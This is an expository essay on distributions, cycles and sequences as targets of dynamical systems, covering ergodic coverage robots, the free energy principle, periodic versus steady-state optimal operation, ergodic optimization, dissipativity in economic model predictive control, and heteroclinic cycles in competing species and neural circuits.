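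Learning from average rewards is still harder than learning from discounted rewards, because discounting shrinks errors at each update. RVI Q-learning is one of the first algorithms proven to converge for average rewards, but the original proof didn't show how fast it converges. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* provides a rate.

### Robots that aim for a distribution

Ergodic coverage is a method of controlling a robot so that the time it spends in each area is proportional to that area's importance, which might be the probability of finding a missing person there. *Real-Time Area Coverage and Target Localization using Receding-Horizon Ergodic Exploration* (2017) lists search and rescue, surveillance and inspection as uses.

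George Mathew and Igor Mezić introduced a widely used measure of success in 2011. As *Ergodic Coverage In Constrained Environments Using Stochastic Trajectory Optimization* (2017) explains, it compares the share of time that the robot has spent at each point with the desired distribution. It does so by breaking both distributions into waves of different lengths:

E = Σ Λₖ (cₖ − ξₖ)².

Here cₖ is the average height of wave k along the robot's path so far, ξₖ is its average height under the desired distribution, and Λₖ is a weight that is smaller for shorter waves. In a corridor one unit long, the waves are cos(kπx). If the robot should cover the corridor evenly, ξₖ is 0 for all k ≥ 1. A robot that has stayed at the left end has c₁ = 1. One that has spent half its time at each end has c₁ = 0, but its c₂ is 1, which shows that it has missed the middle. If it walks back and forth at a steady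 speed, cₖ is 0 for all k ≥ 1 at the end of each trip.

*Scalable Approach to Uncertainty Quantification and Robust Design of Interconnected Dynamical Systems* (2011) derives a controller from this measure. At each moment, the robot moves in the way that reduces E fastest. According to *Fast Ergodic Search with Kernel Functions* (2024), a robot that matches the distribution eventually covers the whole area if the importance is above zero everywhere.

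Such a robot makes up for disturbances. If someone holds it at the left end of the corridor for ten minutes, c₁ rises, and the controller favours the right until the shares balance again. The Lorenz model does not compensate in this way. If someone holds it on its left side for 100 time units and then lets it run for 1,000, it will have spent about 55% of the whole time on the left, because it divides the later time equally. After 10,000 more units the share falls to 50.5%. Like the robot, the model approaches the correct distribution, but only because the extra 100 units become a smaller fraction of the total.

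A trajectory can match a target distribution exactly only in the limit of infinite time, as *Flow Matching Ergodic Coverage* (2025) notes. In practice, many planners choose a fixed duration and find the path that comes closest within it. *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) points out that researchers use "ergodic" both for these paths and for trajectories whose shares of time in each region converge to the target. It argues that convergence is more relevant for a drone on a long monitoring mission, since a path that is best over one chosen duration need not converge. Controllers that act moment by moment achieve convergence under mild assumptions.

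### Do living things aim for a distribution?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from the fact that living things stay within a limited range of states while their surroundings vary. Human body temperature, for example, stays near 37 °C. The principle describes this as a nonequilibrium steady state, in which the probability of each state stays constant although energy keeps flowing through the system. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) states that any "thing" that reaches such a steady state can be interpreted as performing a kind of Bayesian inference, meaning that it revises its beliefs in light of evidence.

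A noisy limit cycle has a steady state of this kind. In the earlier example with dr/dt = r(1 − r²) and b = 0, small random pushes spread the system's states into a ring-shaped cloud around the circle. The principle divides the motion into two parts. One part leads towards more probable states, here the circle, and offsets the noise. The other circulates, here around the ring, without changing any probability, so the system keeps moving while the distribution stays the same.

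To describe a system's dynamics as inference, the free energy principle requires a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states through which the system's inside and outside influence each other. An animal's sense organs and muscles are the usual example. The internal states then carry information about the external ones, and under the principle this information counts as a belief.

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) gives a counterexample to the original form of the principle's central mathematical result. It also shows that different papers use non-equivalent definitions of the Markov blanket, and that key steps need extra assumptions. It does not conclude that the general idea is worthless.

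Other criticisms concern the steady state. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that no organism is ever truly in a steady state, since all organisms age and die. The problem is especially clear for a long-run distribution, because a mortal animal's lifetime is a zero fraction of an infinite future, so the claim can at best describe a limited period. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) adds that the environment must also be in a steady state, which is an odd requirement for an animal that lives through changing seasons or climates.

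Boundaries are also a problem for the principle. X-rays reach the brain without passing through the senses, and a flame's boundary moves as its material changes. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many objections apply only to fixed blankets, and proposes a method that lets blankets move. Raja and colleagues called the principle's reliance on blankets a "trick". *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts that their argument is valid but disputes one of its premises.

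Even if the mathematics were sound, a steady-state distribution would be weak evidence of a goal. A noisy pendulum clock also has one, but the clock does nothing to restore it beyond returning to its regular swing. The coverage robot more clearly has a distribution as its goal, because it records where it has been and acts on the difference between that record and its target.

### The room that is never comfortable

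Suppose a room alternates between an hour at 0 °C and an hour at 40 °C. Its average temperature is 20 °C, but it is never comfortable. If a controller's only goal is an average of 20 °C, the room already meets it and nothing needs to change.

Averaging the discomfort instead of the temperature fixes this. If discomfort is the squared distance from 20 °C, the alternating room scores 400 at every moment, while the house whose thermostat keeps it between 19.5 and 20.5 °C scores about 0.08 on average. A reward can assign any number to each temperature, so average discomfort is still linear in the occupancy measure and an ordinary reward can express this goal.

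A limit on the share of time spent in a state still doesn't control how that time is spread out. A room that is too cold 5% of the time might be cold for 72 minutes every day or for 18 days in a row each winter. The average discomfort could be the same, but the long cold spell might burst the pipes. A designer can add a requirement that the room always stay above 5 °C, written G "above 5 °C". *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) shows how to design controllers that satisfy both temporal formulas and requirements on time shares.

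How much the timing matters depends on how quickly the affected thing responds. Suppose an object closes about 63% of the gap between its temperature and the surrounding air's in ten minutes. If the air switches between 0 and 40 °C every minute, the object stays within about 1 degree of 20 °C. If the air switches every hour, the object swings through almost the full range. The average temperature is a good goal for the object only in the first case.

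A long-run average also allows unlimited delay. A room that stays at 0 °C for a thousand years and at 20 °C ever after has a long-run average of exactly 20 °C. Requiring the average over every ten minutes to stay between 19 and 21 °C prevents this. If the state includes the last ten minutes of temperatures, the requirement is again a goal of staying in a set. A disturbance can push the system out of the set, and an observer can check within minutes whether it has returned.

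## When is cycling better than settling down?

A system judged by its long-run average performance can sometimes do better on a cycle than in any steady state. One reason is that the shape of the objective function can make alternating between two ways of operating better than staying at one in between. Another is that some systems cannot stay in the states that perform best.

### Running an engine in bursts

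Gilbert (1976), in *Vehicle Cruise*, studied a vehicle that must keep up a certain average speed on as little fuel as possible. Its speed V changes at the rate

dV/dt = T − D(V),

where T is the engine's thrust and D(V) is the drag, in units that make full thrust and top speed both 1. The engine burns fuel at the rate F(T).

In one example, F(T) is 0.05 + 1.2T up to half thrust and 0.25 + 0.8T above it, so extra thrust costs less once the engine is working hard. At a quarter of its top speed the vehicle meets a drag of 0.166, and steady driving burns 0.249. Suppose the engine instead switches rapidly between full thrust and none, and runs 16.6% of the time. The speed hardly changes, and the average fuel rate is

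0.166 × 1.05 + 0.834 × 0.05 = 0.216,

which is 13% lower.

On the graph of F, mixing two operating points gives a point on the straight line between them, so mixing saves fuel only where the curve lies above that line. A convex curve, which bends upwards, never does. If F and D are both convex, no cycle uses less fuel than steady driving at the same average speed. The speed returns to its starting value after each cycle, so the average thrust equals the average drag. Because D is convex, the average drag is at least the drag at the average speed. Because F is convex, the average fuel rate is at least the rate at the average thrust.

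Gilbert also considered slow switching, in which the vehicle holds one speed for a long time and then another. This never helps if no average speed is required, because the vehicle can keep to the more economical of the two.

### Testing a steady state with small oscillations

To find out whether oscillation could improve a steady state, engineers calculate what a small oscillation at each frequency would do to the average cost. For Gilbert's vehicle the calculation is short. If the speed varies as V + a cos ωt, with a small, the average fuel rate changes by about

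(a²/4) × [F″ × (D′² + ω²) + F′ × D″].

One prime denotes a curve's slope and two denote its curvature, which is positive where the curve bends upwards. A fast enough oscillation saves fuel if F bends downwards, and a slow one saves fuel if D bends downwards sharply enough.

The test applies only to small oscillations. In the example above, F is straight around the steady thrust and D bends upwards, so the formula is positive at every frequency and a small oscillation always wastes fuel. But switching between full thrust and none saves 13% of the fuel, because it reaches the part of F where extra thrust takes less fuel.

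### Aircraft, reactors and fish

Steady aircraft cruise fails a more general version of this test. Shankar, Kelley and Cliff (1989), in *Aircraft Cruise-Dash Optimization Periodic versus Steady-State Solutions*, credit this discovery to Speyer, who found a band of frequencies at which small oscillations save fuel. They calculated the best cycle for one aircraft model, which rises and sinks while its engine alternates between full thrust and none. This cycle burns about 2% less fuel than the best steady flight. The advantage shrank to about half a percent as they put more weight on flight time, and at high enough weights steady flight passed the test. They left open whether such a small saving justifies the more complicated flying.

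*Fuel-Optimal Periodic Control of Passenger Cars in Cruise*, a study from Argonne National Laboratory, found that periodic driving used up to 4.8% less fuel than steady driving in a model that includes gear changes.

Chemical engineers have discussed varying the feed of a reactor since the 1960s, and the gains there may be larger. In calculations for one model of methanol production, varying carbon monoxide pressure and feed flow together gives up to 33.5% more methanol than the best steady operation, when the only goal is output. MPI Magdeburg's *Dynamic operation*, a Max Planck institute's account of its research, reports that a fast approximate method agrees well with full numerical optimization for this reaction. In experiments on a simpler reactor, the institute varied the concentration and flow of the feed, and it calls their relative timing the essential parameter for beating the steady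 state.

Cycling can outperform steady operation partly because it changes how much raw material the reactor receives. If feed concentration and flow both vary as sine waves by 50% around their averages and peak together, the reactor receives 12.5% more raw material than with a steady feed at the same averages. If one peaks when the other is lowest, it receives 12.5% less. A fair comparison therefore has to count the raw material used as well as the product made.

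Many fish alternate between bursts of tail beating and coasting. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it rises with the cube. Because that curve is convex, a fish whose speed swings by 20% either way would need about 6% more power than at a steady speed if nothing else changed. But *Burst-and-coast swimmers optimize gait by adapting unique intrinsic cycle* explains that a coasting fish holds its body straight and so loses less energy to the water. The fish therefore alternates between two power curves, and the energy it saves on the lower one can exceed the extra energy that uneven speed requires.

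Measurements differ on whether fish save energy by swimming unsteadily. According to *The Kinematics and Dynamics of Schizopygopsis malacanthus Swimming during Ucrit Testing*, Wu and colleagues found that burst-and-coast swimming in still water took 45% less energy than steady swimming, with a drag coefficient of 0.060 while coasting and 0.242 while swimming. In the article's own experiment, fish swimming against a current in a tank used 1.27 to 3.33 times as much energy when they swam unsteadily as when they swam steadily. The article attributes the difference mainly to the coasting in the still-water experiment.

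### A best state that does not last

Gilbert's vehicle can hold any speed up to its maximum. A chaotic system may have no way to stay where it is paid best. Take the doubling rule for a number x between 0 and 1, and let the payoff at each step be

p = cos(2π(x − 1/2)).

The payoff is highest at x = 1/2, where it is 1. But the next state after 1/2 is 0, the rule's only resting state, where the payoff stays at −1.

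| Path | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1/2, then 0 forever | −1 |
| cycle 1/3, 2/3 | 0.5 |
| cycle 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 0.17 |
| typical chaotic path | 0 |

Passing close to 1/2 does not help either. At 0.501 the system gains 1, but it then jumps to 0.002 and loses about 6.6 in the seven steps it takes to get away from 0.

No path does better than the two-step cycle. The payoff follows a rule of its own,

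next p = 1 − 2p²,

which comes from the formula for the cosine of a doubled angle. In the long run p and next p have the same average, P. The average of p² is at least P², because squaring is convex. So P is at most 1 − 2P², and this holds only if P is at most 1/2. To reach 1/2, the payoff must have no lasting variation, as on the cycle between 1/3 and 2/3.

Holding the system on that unstable cycle with small corrections would raise the average from 0 to 0.5.

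### Why short cycles usually win

Ergodic optimization is the study of the highest long-run average payoff that any path of a given system can reach. *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems* (Jenkinson, 2017) surveys the field and treats the doubling rule as its model problem. The best path there depends on where the payoff peaks. Resting at 0 is best if the peak is at 0, but if the peak is at 1/4, the best path is the cycle 1/15, 2/15, 4/15, 8/15, which averages 0.48.

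Thierry Bousch proved that for every position of the peak, exactly one long-run distribution is best. All its states lie within half of the circle formed by joining 0 to 1. No half circle contains the cycle 1/5, 2/5, 4/5, 3/5, so that cycle is never the best for a payoff of this form. For almost every position of the peak, the best distribution belongs to a single cycle. In the exceptional cases, which have probability zero, the best path never repeats.

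In *Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems*, Hunt and Ott (1996) proposed that, in chaotic systems generally, the highest average of a smooth payoff usually comes from a short unstable cycle, and they gave numerical evidence for this. In a longer paper that year, *Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems Occur at Low Period*, they varied a parameter of the payoff and found that the share of parameter values for which the best cycle had p or more steps fell exponentially as p grew.

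A shorter cycle usually does better than a long one because the long one can be split. A long cycle must at some point nearly return to a state it has already visited. Splitting it there gives two shorter cycles that pass through nearly the same states, so its average payoff is close to the weighted average of theirs. The better of the two therefore averages about as much as the long cycle, or more. With the payoff that peaks at 1/2, the five-step cycle starting at 5/31 averages 0.33. It splits into the three-step cycle in the table, which averages 0.17, and the two-step cycle, which averages 0.5, giving a weighted average of 0.30.

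Zoldi and Greenside (1997), in *Comment on "Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems"*, objected that short cycles do not win in the Lorenz model if the payoff is the heat that the fluid carries upwards. With the usual settings this heat averages

1 + (average of z)/14,

relative to a fluid at rest. It is 2.68 on the chaotic attractor and 2.93 at the two steady states with convection. Among 718 unstable loops, the shortest carried less heat than the chaotic motion did. The best were long, lopsided loops that lingered near one of the steady states, and none of them could match it.

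Settling down is therefore better than cycling in this case, although something would have to hold the system at an unstable steady state. Yang, Hunt and Ott (2000) accepted that the best path is often an unstable steady state in systems that move continuously. They also found that longer cycles may be best when the system is close to a crisis, a sudden change in its attractor.

Finding the best cycle in such a system is hard because an ordinary simulation drifts away from it. In *Finding unstable periodic orbits*, Lakshmi, Fantuzzi and colleagues (2021) first use polynomial optimization to locate the cycle roughly. They then add a control that makes the cycle less unstable, find it, and track it as they reduce the control to zero.

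### What the theorems require

Gonzalo Contreras proved the first general theorem in *Ground States are generically a Periodic Orbit* (2013; journal version 2016). It applies to expanding systems, in which each step moves nearby states further apart by at least a fixed factor, and to Lipschitz payoffs, which differ between two states by at most a constant times their distance. An arbitrarily small change to any such payoff can make a single cycle the unique best, and a single cycle is still uniquely best for all payoffs close enough to the new one. *Growth and performance of the periodic orbits of a nonlinear driven oscillator* (2020) notes that, by contrast, an arbitrarily small change in the payoff can displace a best path that never repeats.

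The theorem fails for payoffs that are only continuous. For typical payoffs of this kind, the best long-run distribution is unique but spreads over the whole state space, as Gao, Shen and Zhang (2025) explain in *Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map*.

Contreras's result also leaves open how probable the exceptions are, because payoffs that are "typical" in his sense can still be unlikely to turn up at random. Gao and colleagues proved Hunt and Ott's conjecture, which is about probability, for smooth payoffs and a large class of expanding circle maps, including all the analytic ones. In a typical family of such payoffs, a single cycle is best for almost every parameter value.

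Hao, Koval and Li did the same for Lipschitz payoffs on subshifts of finite type in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures* (2026). A state in such a system is an endless sequence of symbols that contains no block from a finite forbidden list, and each step deletes the first symbol, much as doubling deletes the first binary digit. They make "almost every payoff" precise by fixing a suitable probability distribution over small changes. For any starting payoff, adding a change drawn from this distribution makes a single cycle the best with probability 1.

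Chaos alone does not ensure that the best path is typically a cycle, however. In *Typical periodic optimization for dynamical systems*, Huang, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) extended Contreras's theorem to all sofic shifts, a wider class of sequence systems that includes, for example, the set of sequences of 0s and 1s with an even number of 0s between any two 1s. But they also built a system in which cycles can approximate every long-run distribution, yet for some payoff and all payoffs close to it, the best path never repeats.

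### When the steady state is best

Model predictive control is a common way to run industrial plants. At each step, the controller uses a model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step of the plan, and plans again. Usually it aims to keep the plant at a set point chosen in advance. Economic model predictive control instead minimises the running cost directly, so it may leave the set point if varying the operating conditions is cheaper. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives a version whose average performance is no worse than that of the best steady state.

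Whether such a controller should settle depends on a property called dissipativity. A system is dissipative with respect to its best steady state if there is a bounded function S of the state, the storage function, such that

S(next state) − S(state) ≤ cost now − cost at the best steady state

for every permitted state and action. Adding this up over n steps leaves S(last state) − S(first state) on the left, which stays bounded however long the run. Dividing by n shows that no path can have a lower long-run average cost than the steady state.

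*Convergent Economic Model Predictive Control through parameter-varying storage functions for dissipativity* (2022) notes that the converse holds under a mild assumption about how freely one can steer the system, so a storage function exists if the steady state is best. Strict dissipativity adds to the inequality a penalty that grows with distance from the steady state. The 2026 analysis uses strict dissipativity to prove that the plant converges, and allows the target to be a set of equally good steady states.

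The same idea works for cycles. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019) treats a steady state as a cycle of one step, and describes conditions under which no other path has a better average than a given cycle. The doubling rule provides a small example. With S = p/3, one can check that

1/2 − p = (next p − p)/3 + (2p − 1)²/6.

The left side is how far the payoff falls below the cycle's payoff of 1/2. The first term on the right is the change in S, and the second is a loss that is zero only when p = 1/2. At x = 1/2 the system's payoff is 1/2 above the cycle's, but S falls by 2/3, and the remaining 1/6 is the loss. The system is then at 0, where S is at its minimum and cannot fall further to raise the payoff above 1/2.

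In ergodic optimization, the same kind of function with the opposite sign is called a sub-action. Gao and colleagues note that a sub-action always exists for an expanding map of the circle and a smooth payoff.

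## Can the target be a sequence of states visited in order?

A clock passes through the states of its cycle in a fixed order and at a steady pace. Some systems move through a series of nearly resting states in a fixed order, but may stay at each one for a long or a short time. The simplest mathematical model of this behaviour is the heteroclinic cycle, a closed chain of unstable resting states joined by trajectories that lead from each to the next.

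### Three species that take turns

The best-known heteroclinic cycle comes from a 1975 model by Robert May and Warren Leonard, in which three species compete as in the game of rock, paper, scissors. Let a, b and c be their population sizes, as fractions of the size each species would reach alone. They change at the rates

da/dt = a(1 − a − βb − αc)

db/dt = b(1 − b − βc − αa)

dc/dt = c(1 − c − βa − αb).

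If α = 0.8 and β = 1.3, species A suffers more from B than from its own kind, but less from C, so B displaces A and A displaces C. In the same way, C displaces B. Jaramillo, Mrad and Stepien (2022), in *Dynamics of a linearly-perturbed May-Leonard competition model*, note that such competition seems rare in nature, but give the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards and three strains of *E. coli* as examples.

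When only A is present, with a = 1, the system is at rest. If a few individuals of the other two species are added, the population of B grows at the rate 1 − α = 0.2 and that of C shrinks at the rate β − 1 = 0.3, while a small deviation of a from 1 shrinks at the rate 1. The eigenvalues of the resting state are therefore 0.2, −0.3 and −1. Because one is positive and two are negative, the state is a saddle, which the system approaches along some directions and leaves along another. B eventually takes over, and B alone is a saddle of the same kind, at which C grows and A shrinks.

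In most systems, almost any small change in the equations breaks a trajectory that runs from one saddle to another. Here the trajectory survives small changes because an extinct species cannot come back. While C is absent, the system stays in the plane c = 0. B is the only stable state in that plane, so the trajectory that leaves A ends at B.

### Each stay is longer than the last

Suppose A's stay lasts from the moment C falls below some low level h until the moment B rises above it, and call its length T. During the stay, C shrinks from h to h e^(−(β−1)T). In the next stay, at B, it is C that grows, and it has to climb back to h at the rate 1 − α. This takes a time T′ for which (1 − α)T′ = (β − 1)T, so

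T′ = T × (β − 1)/(1 − α) = T × 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 T.

The calculation leaves out the quick switch between stays, which matters less and less as the stays lengthen.

The system approaches the cycle if this ratio exceeds 1, which means β − 1 > 1 − α, or α + β > 2. *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026) gives the same condition. If the sum is below 2, the system settles at a point where all three species coexist, each at 1/(1 + α + β) of its full size. If the sum is exactly 2, the system has a family of loops, none of which attracts its neighbours.

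The species need not be equally matched. Afraimovich, Rabinovich and Varona (2002), in *Heteroclinic Contours in Neural Ensembles and the Winnerless Competition Principle*, show that with three unequal species the cycle attracts if the three ratios multiply to more than 1, so a stay can be shorter than the one before it as long as each full round is longer than the last. They prove a similar theorem for more competitors. Differences in how fast the species grow alone don't affect whether the cycle attracts, because the growth rates cancel over a full round in the eigenvalues that Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) give for this case.

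With four competitors in a ring, the system can also come to rest with two species surviving together. *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities* (2026) finds conditions in which the survivors are species 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. For nearly all the heteroclinic cycles in this model, stability again depends on whether the system is closer to the cycle after one round.

### Averages that never settle

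The share of time the system spends in each region approaches a fixed value on a limit cycle or the Lorenz attractor, but not on an attracting heteroclinic cycle, where each new stay is long enough to change the average. If the first stay lasts 20 time units, the next ones go as follows.

| Stay | Dominant species | Length | A's share of the time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | B | 30 | 40% |
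| 3 | C | 45 | 21% |
| 4 | A | 67.5 | 54% |
| 5 | B | 101 | 33% |
| 6 | C | 152 | 21% |
| 7 | A | 228 | 49% |
| 8 | B | 342 | 32% |
| 9 | C | 513 | 21% |

The share keeps swinging between 21% and a peak that falls towards 47%, and each swing lasts 3.4 times as long as the one before. Jaramillo and colleagues credit Gaunersdorfer with the general result that the averages spiral out towards the boundary of a polygon instead of converging.

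A goal stated as a long-run average therefore has no definite value here. If we take the lowest value that each average keeps returning to, A, B and C each dominate 21% of the time, which leaves 37% unaccounted for.

The stays also can't keep growing in a real population. By the end of the ninth stay, the fading species has shrunk to about 10⁻⁶⁷ of its full size. If each species has a million members when it dominates, the fading species is down to about one individual at the end of the third stay, and C dies out during the fourth. B then takes over from A, but C is no longer there to displace it, so the cycle stops with B dominant.

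### What noise changes

If random disturbances keep every population from falling below some small level η, the stays stop lengthening. The next species then always starts from about η, and a stay lasts about

(1/λ) ln(1/η),

where λ is the saddle's positive eigenvalue. Rabinovich, Huerta and colleagues (2008), in *Transient Cognitive Dynamics, Metastability, and Decision Making*, use this formula. With λ = 0.2 and noise of one in a million, a stay lasts 5 × 13.8 = 69 time units, and a full round about 207. In the table, the fourth stay already comes close to this length. Noise a thousand times weaker would lengthen each stay only to 104 time units.

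Noise thus gives the cycle a typical period and lets each species' time average settle at a third. Mutation has a similar effect. When Jaramillo and colleagues let each species mutate into the other two at a low rate, their simulations showed an ordinary limit cycle instead of a heteroclinic one. At mutation rates of 1/6 or more, coexistence was stable at any strength of competition.

A heteroclinic cycle may also explain why the model laser in *Discrete time crystals and heteroclinic switching in actively mode-locked semiconductor lasers* (2026) kept switching between four equivalent states at some settings, extremely slowly and with no sign of approaching a regular cycle. The paper proposes this explanation and adds that weak effects missing from the simplified equations might keep the suppressed pulses from vanishing and so make the switching regular.

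### Competition without a winner

In *Dynamical Encoding by Networks of Competing Neuron Groups* (2001), Mikhail Rabinovich and colleagues proposed that brains use such cycles to represent what an animal senses. In this process, which they called winnerless competition, groups of neurons inhibit one another, as the species do, and take turns being active. It requires unequal inhibition, because a network of this type always comes to rest if the neurons in every pair inhibit each other equally.

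A stimulus can change which neurons take part and how strongly they inhibit one another, so each stimulus can produce its own sequence. With N neurons, there are about e × (N − 1)! possible sequences, or about 986,000 for ten neurons. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have only 1,024 combinations.

The sequence need not form a closed loop. A stable heteroclinic channel is a narrow tube of trajectories around a chain of saddles, and a system that enters the tube passes the saddles in order. The channel holds if each saddle squeezes trajectories together faster than it drives them away. If the squeezing rate is 1.5 times the escape rate, a deviation of 0.01 on arrival becomes about 0.001 on departure and 0.00003 after the next saddle, ignoring constant factors.

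The order is reproducible even though none of the states in the channel is an attractor. Rabinovich and colleagues simulated a network of 20 competing groups ten times, each time from a different random starting state. The runs differed briefly at first, but then the groups became active in the same order and at nearly the same intervals. They also proved that a system with a channel still has one after any sufficiently small change to its equations. A single saddle-to-saddle trajectory usually lacks this robustness.

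### Odours in the locust brain

The idea grew out of research on how insects smell. In a locust, about 90,000 receptor neurons in the antenna send signals to the antennal lobe, a small network of about 800 projection neurons and 300 inhibitory neurons, according to *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*. The projection neurons carry the network's output, and each odour makes them fire in a complicated pattern over time. Rabinovich, Huerta and colleagues, in *Sensory Coding with Dynamically Competitive Networks*, stress that these patterns are hard to predict, but each is specific to its odour and recurs reliably when the odour does.

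A heteroclinic channel would produce such a sequence, but so would other mechanisms. *Modelling Odor Decoding in the Antennal Lobe* compares a model with recordings and suggests that an odour corresponds to a sequence of perhaps four or five states. The number is an estimate based on how long the neurons' activity takes to change, which is 50 to 300 milliseconds. Buckley and Nowotny (2011), in *Transient dynamics between displaced fixed points*, point out that earlier work with realistic model neurons obtained heteroclinic cycles only by making unusual assumptions about the synapses. They propose that an odour moves the network's resting state and that the pattern of activity is the network's path to the new resting state. The target would then be an ordinary fixed point rather than the sequence itself.

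The review *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* calls it challenging and subtle to distinguish a smooth path from a series of steps. A smooth path can look like a series of steps when the data are noisy, and the reverse can also happen.

### A hunting sea slug

*Clione limacina* is a small sea slug that hunts another mollusc without being able to see it. It normally swims with its head up. When it detects prey, it swims in small circles whose plane changes irregularly, which takes it through the surrounding water in all directions.

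*Clione* senses which way is down with a hollow organ in which a tiny stone rests on 9 to 11 receptor neurons. Varona, Rabinovich and colleagues (2002), in *Winnerless competition between sensory neurons generates chaos*, suggest that these neurons also organize the animal's search for prey. During a hunt, a special neuron excites all of them. Earlier recordings from pairs of receptor neurons had shown that about 30% inhibit each other, with unequal strengths. Other researchers had found that the slug's nervous system still sends out irregular commands like those of a hunt after it is removed from the body and treated with a drug, so the irregularity does not come from the moving body.

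Their model has six receptor neurons, one for each direction. When only the stone presses on a neuron, that neuron wins and the slug rights itself. When the hunting neuron is active, no neuron wins, and the activity is chaotic, with two positive Lyapunov exponents, 0.016 and 0.004. The neurons still become active in a fixed order, but how long each one stays active varies unpredictably.

The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because it comes from models that show only that winnerless competition could produce the search. Varona and colleagues' model links 12 of the 15 possible pairs of neurons, half of them weakly. They guessed the strengths of the connections, but report that the chaos does not depend on the exact values. A later and more detailed model, in *Transformation of Context-dependent Sensory Dynamics into Motor Behavior*, connects the receptor neurons to the central pattern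 generator that drives the wings. It reproduces the steady rhythm of ordinary swimming and the irregular rhythm of hunting.

### Taste in the rat brain

The evidence from rats comes from the gustatory cortex, the brain region that processes taste. *Natural stimuli evoke dynamic sequences of states in sensory cortical ensembles* (2007) describes the response to a taste as a sequence of distinct states, each with its own set of firing rates across a group of neurons. Researchers find the states with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assumes the group is always in one of a few states and estimates which one from the firing.

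*Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* applied the method to groups of 3 to 9 neurons, recorded together for five seconds before and after a taste. The researchers counted a state only if the model assigned it a probability above 80% for at least 50 consecutive milliseconds. Several neurons changed their firing rates together at each switch between states, and these switches occurred at seemingly random times.

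*Impact of precisely-timed inhibition of gustatory cortex on taste behavior* tested whether the switches affect the animal's behavior. One of the later states reflects how pleasant a taste is, and the switch to it comes between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the taste. Soon afterwards, a rat that dislikes the taste gapes to get rid of it. The researchers silenced the region for half a second in the middle of this period, which affected the gaping only when the switch had not yet happened. This is good evidence that the switch is a real event that affects behavior. Averaging over trials would have hidden it.

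It is weaker evidence for saddles. *Modeling sequential cognitive states via population level cortical dynamics* (2026), which builds a cortical model on heteroclinic cycles, treats them as a convenient template and lists other mechanisms that could produce the sequences, including noise that pushes the brain from one true attractor to another. In principle, the lengths of the stays could distinguish saddles from attractors. Escape from an attractor is about equally likely at every moment, so the lengths typically vary by about as much as their average. A stay at the saddle in the earlier example would average about 70 time units and typically vary by only about 6. But with so few neurons in each recording, it is hard to time the switches precisely enough for this test. The same method has also found states in mice that had learned to lick left or right depending on a taste. *Temporal progression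 along discrete coding states during decision-making* reports 16 sessions in four mice, with about 200 trials in each.

### Wandering in no fixed order

Kensuke Ikeda, Kunihiko Kaneko and Ichiro Tsuda drew attention to a related kind of motion called chaotic itinerancy, in which a system settles into an orderly pattern for a while, becomes chaotic, and then settles into another pattern or returns to the same one. The orderly patterns are called attractor ruins. They draw the system in as an attractor does but let it escape.

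The logistic map gives an example of a ruin. Just above r = 3.8284, it has a stable cycle of three numbers. Just below this value, the cycle no longer exists, but x stays near the three numbers for many steps, then moves away chaotically, and later returns. The closer r is to 3.8284, the longer x stays near them. This map has one ruin, whereas in chaotic itinerancy the system moves among several.

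In a heteroclinic channel, each state nearly always leads to the same next state, while in chaotic itinerancy the next state is unpredictable, as *Analysis of the Chaotic Itinerancy Phenomenon using Entropy and Clustering* (2025) explains. Rabinovich and colleagues chose channels because a brain has to be able to repeat a sequence. Others have used itinerancy in models of working memory to explain how thoughts might switch spontaneously.

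Chaotic itinerancy has no rigorous definition, so it is hard to establish whether a given system shows it. People can recognise it by eye in simulations, but the exact boundaries of a ruin are hard to find. The 2025 paper looks for periods of low entropy, groups them into candidate ruins with a clustering algorithm, and tests whether the order of visits is random. *Set-Oriented Approach to the Analysis of Chaotic Itinerancy* (2026) divides the state space into a grid and looks for groups of cells that the system seldom leaves. Such tools can make the claim precise for a simulation with known equations. Brain recordings cover few neurons for short periods, and noise can also cause switches in a random order, so evidence of itinerancy in brains has other possible explanations.

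### Controllers that can wait

A heteroclinic cycle is useful for controlling a robot because a small, well-timed signal can greatly change its timing. Suppose each saddle stands for one step of a task, such as reaching, gripping or pulling. With noise of one millionth, the controller moves to the next step after about 69 time units. If a touch sensor raises the next step's activity from a millionth to a thousandth at the start of the current step, the controller moves on after only about 35. If a signal instead lowers that activity's growth rate from 0.2 to −0.05, the current step becomes stable and the robot waits until the signal ends.

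A limit cycle can also respond to its surroundings, but it does not normally stop and wait. A system that waits for a sensor's signal will respond the same way to a disturbance as large as the signal. Robotics researchers have also used winnerless competition for perception. Each class of sensor readings produces a different sequence, which the robot uses to choose its actions.

Similar models have spread beyond brains and animals. *Maximally chaotic competition for attention in the cultural domain* (2026) models cultural items that compete for people's attention. If competition is weak, all the items coexist, and if it is strong, one takes all the attention. At intermediate strengths, under some conditions, attention keeps shifting from one dominant item to another, either periodically or chaotically.

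### A goal or a route

In the May-Leonard model without noise, the target in Flint's sense is the whole loop, made up of the three single-species states and the paths between them. Its basin contains every starting point at which all three species are present, except those with exactly equal numbers. The loop is a curve, so at a resolution of 1/1024, reaching it narrows the system's state by about 20 bits, roughly as much as reaching a limit cycle. However, the system stays longer near each successive single-species state, while the switches take about the same time, so eventually it is almost always close to one of these three points. Knowing this narrows its state by 30 − log₂ 3 = 28.4 bits. The three points are still not a target on their own, because the system keeps leaving each one for the next.

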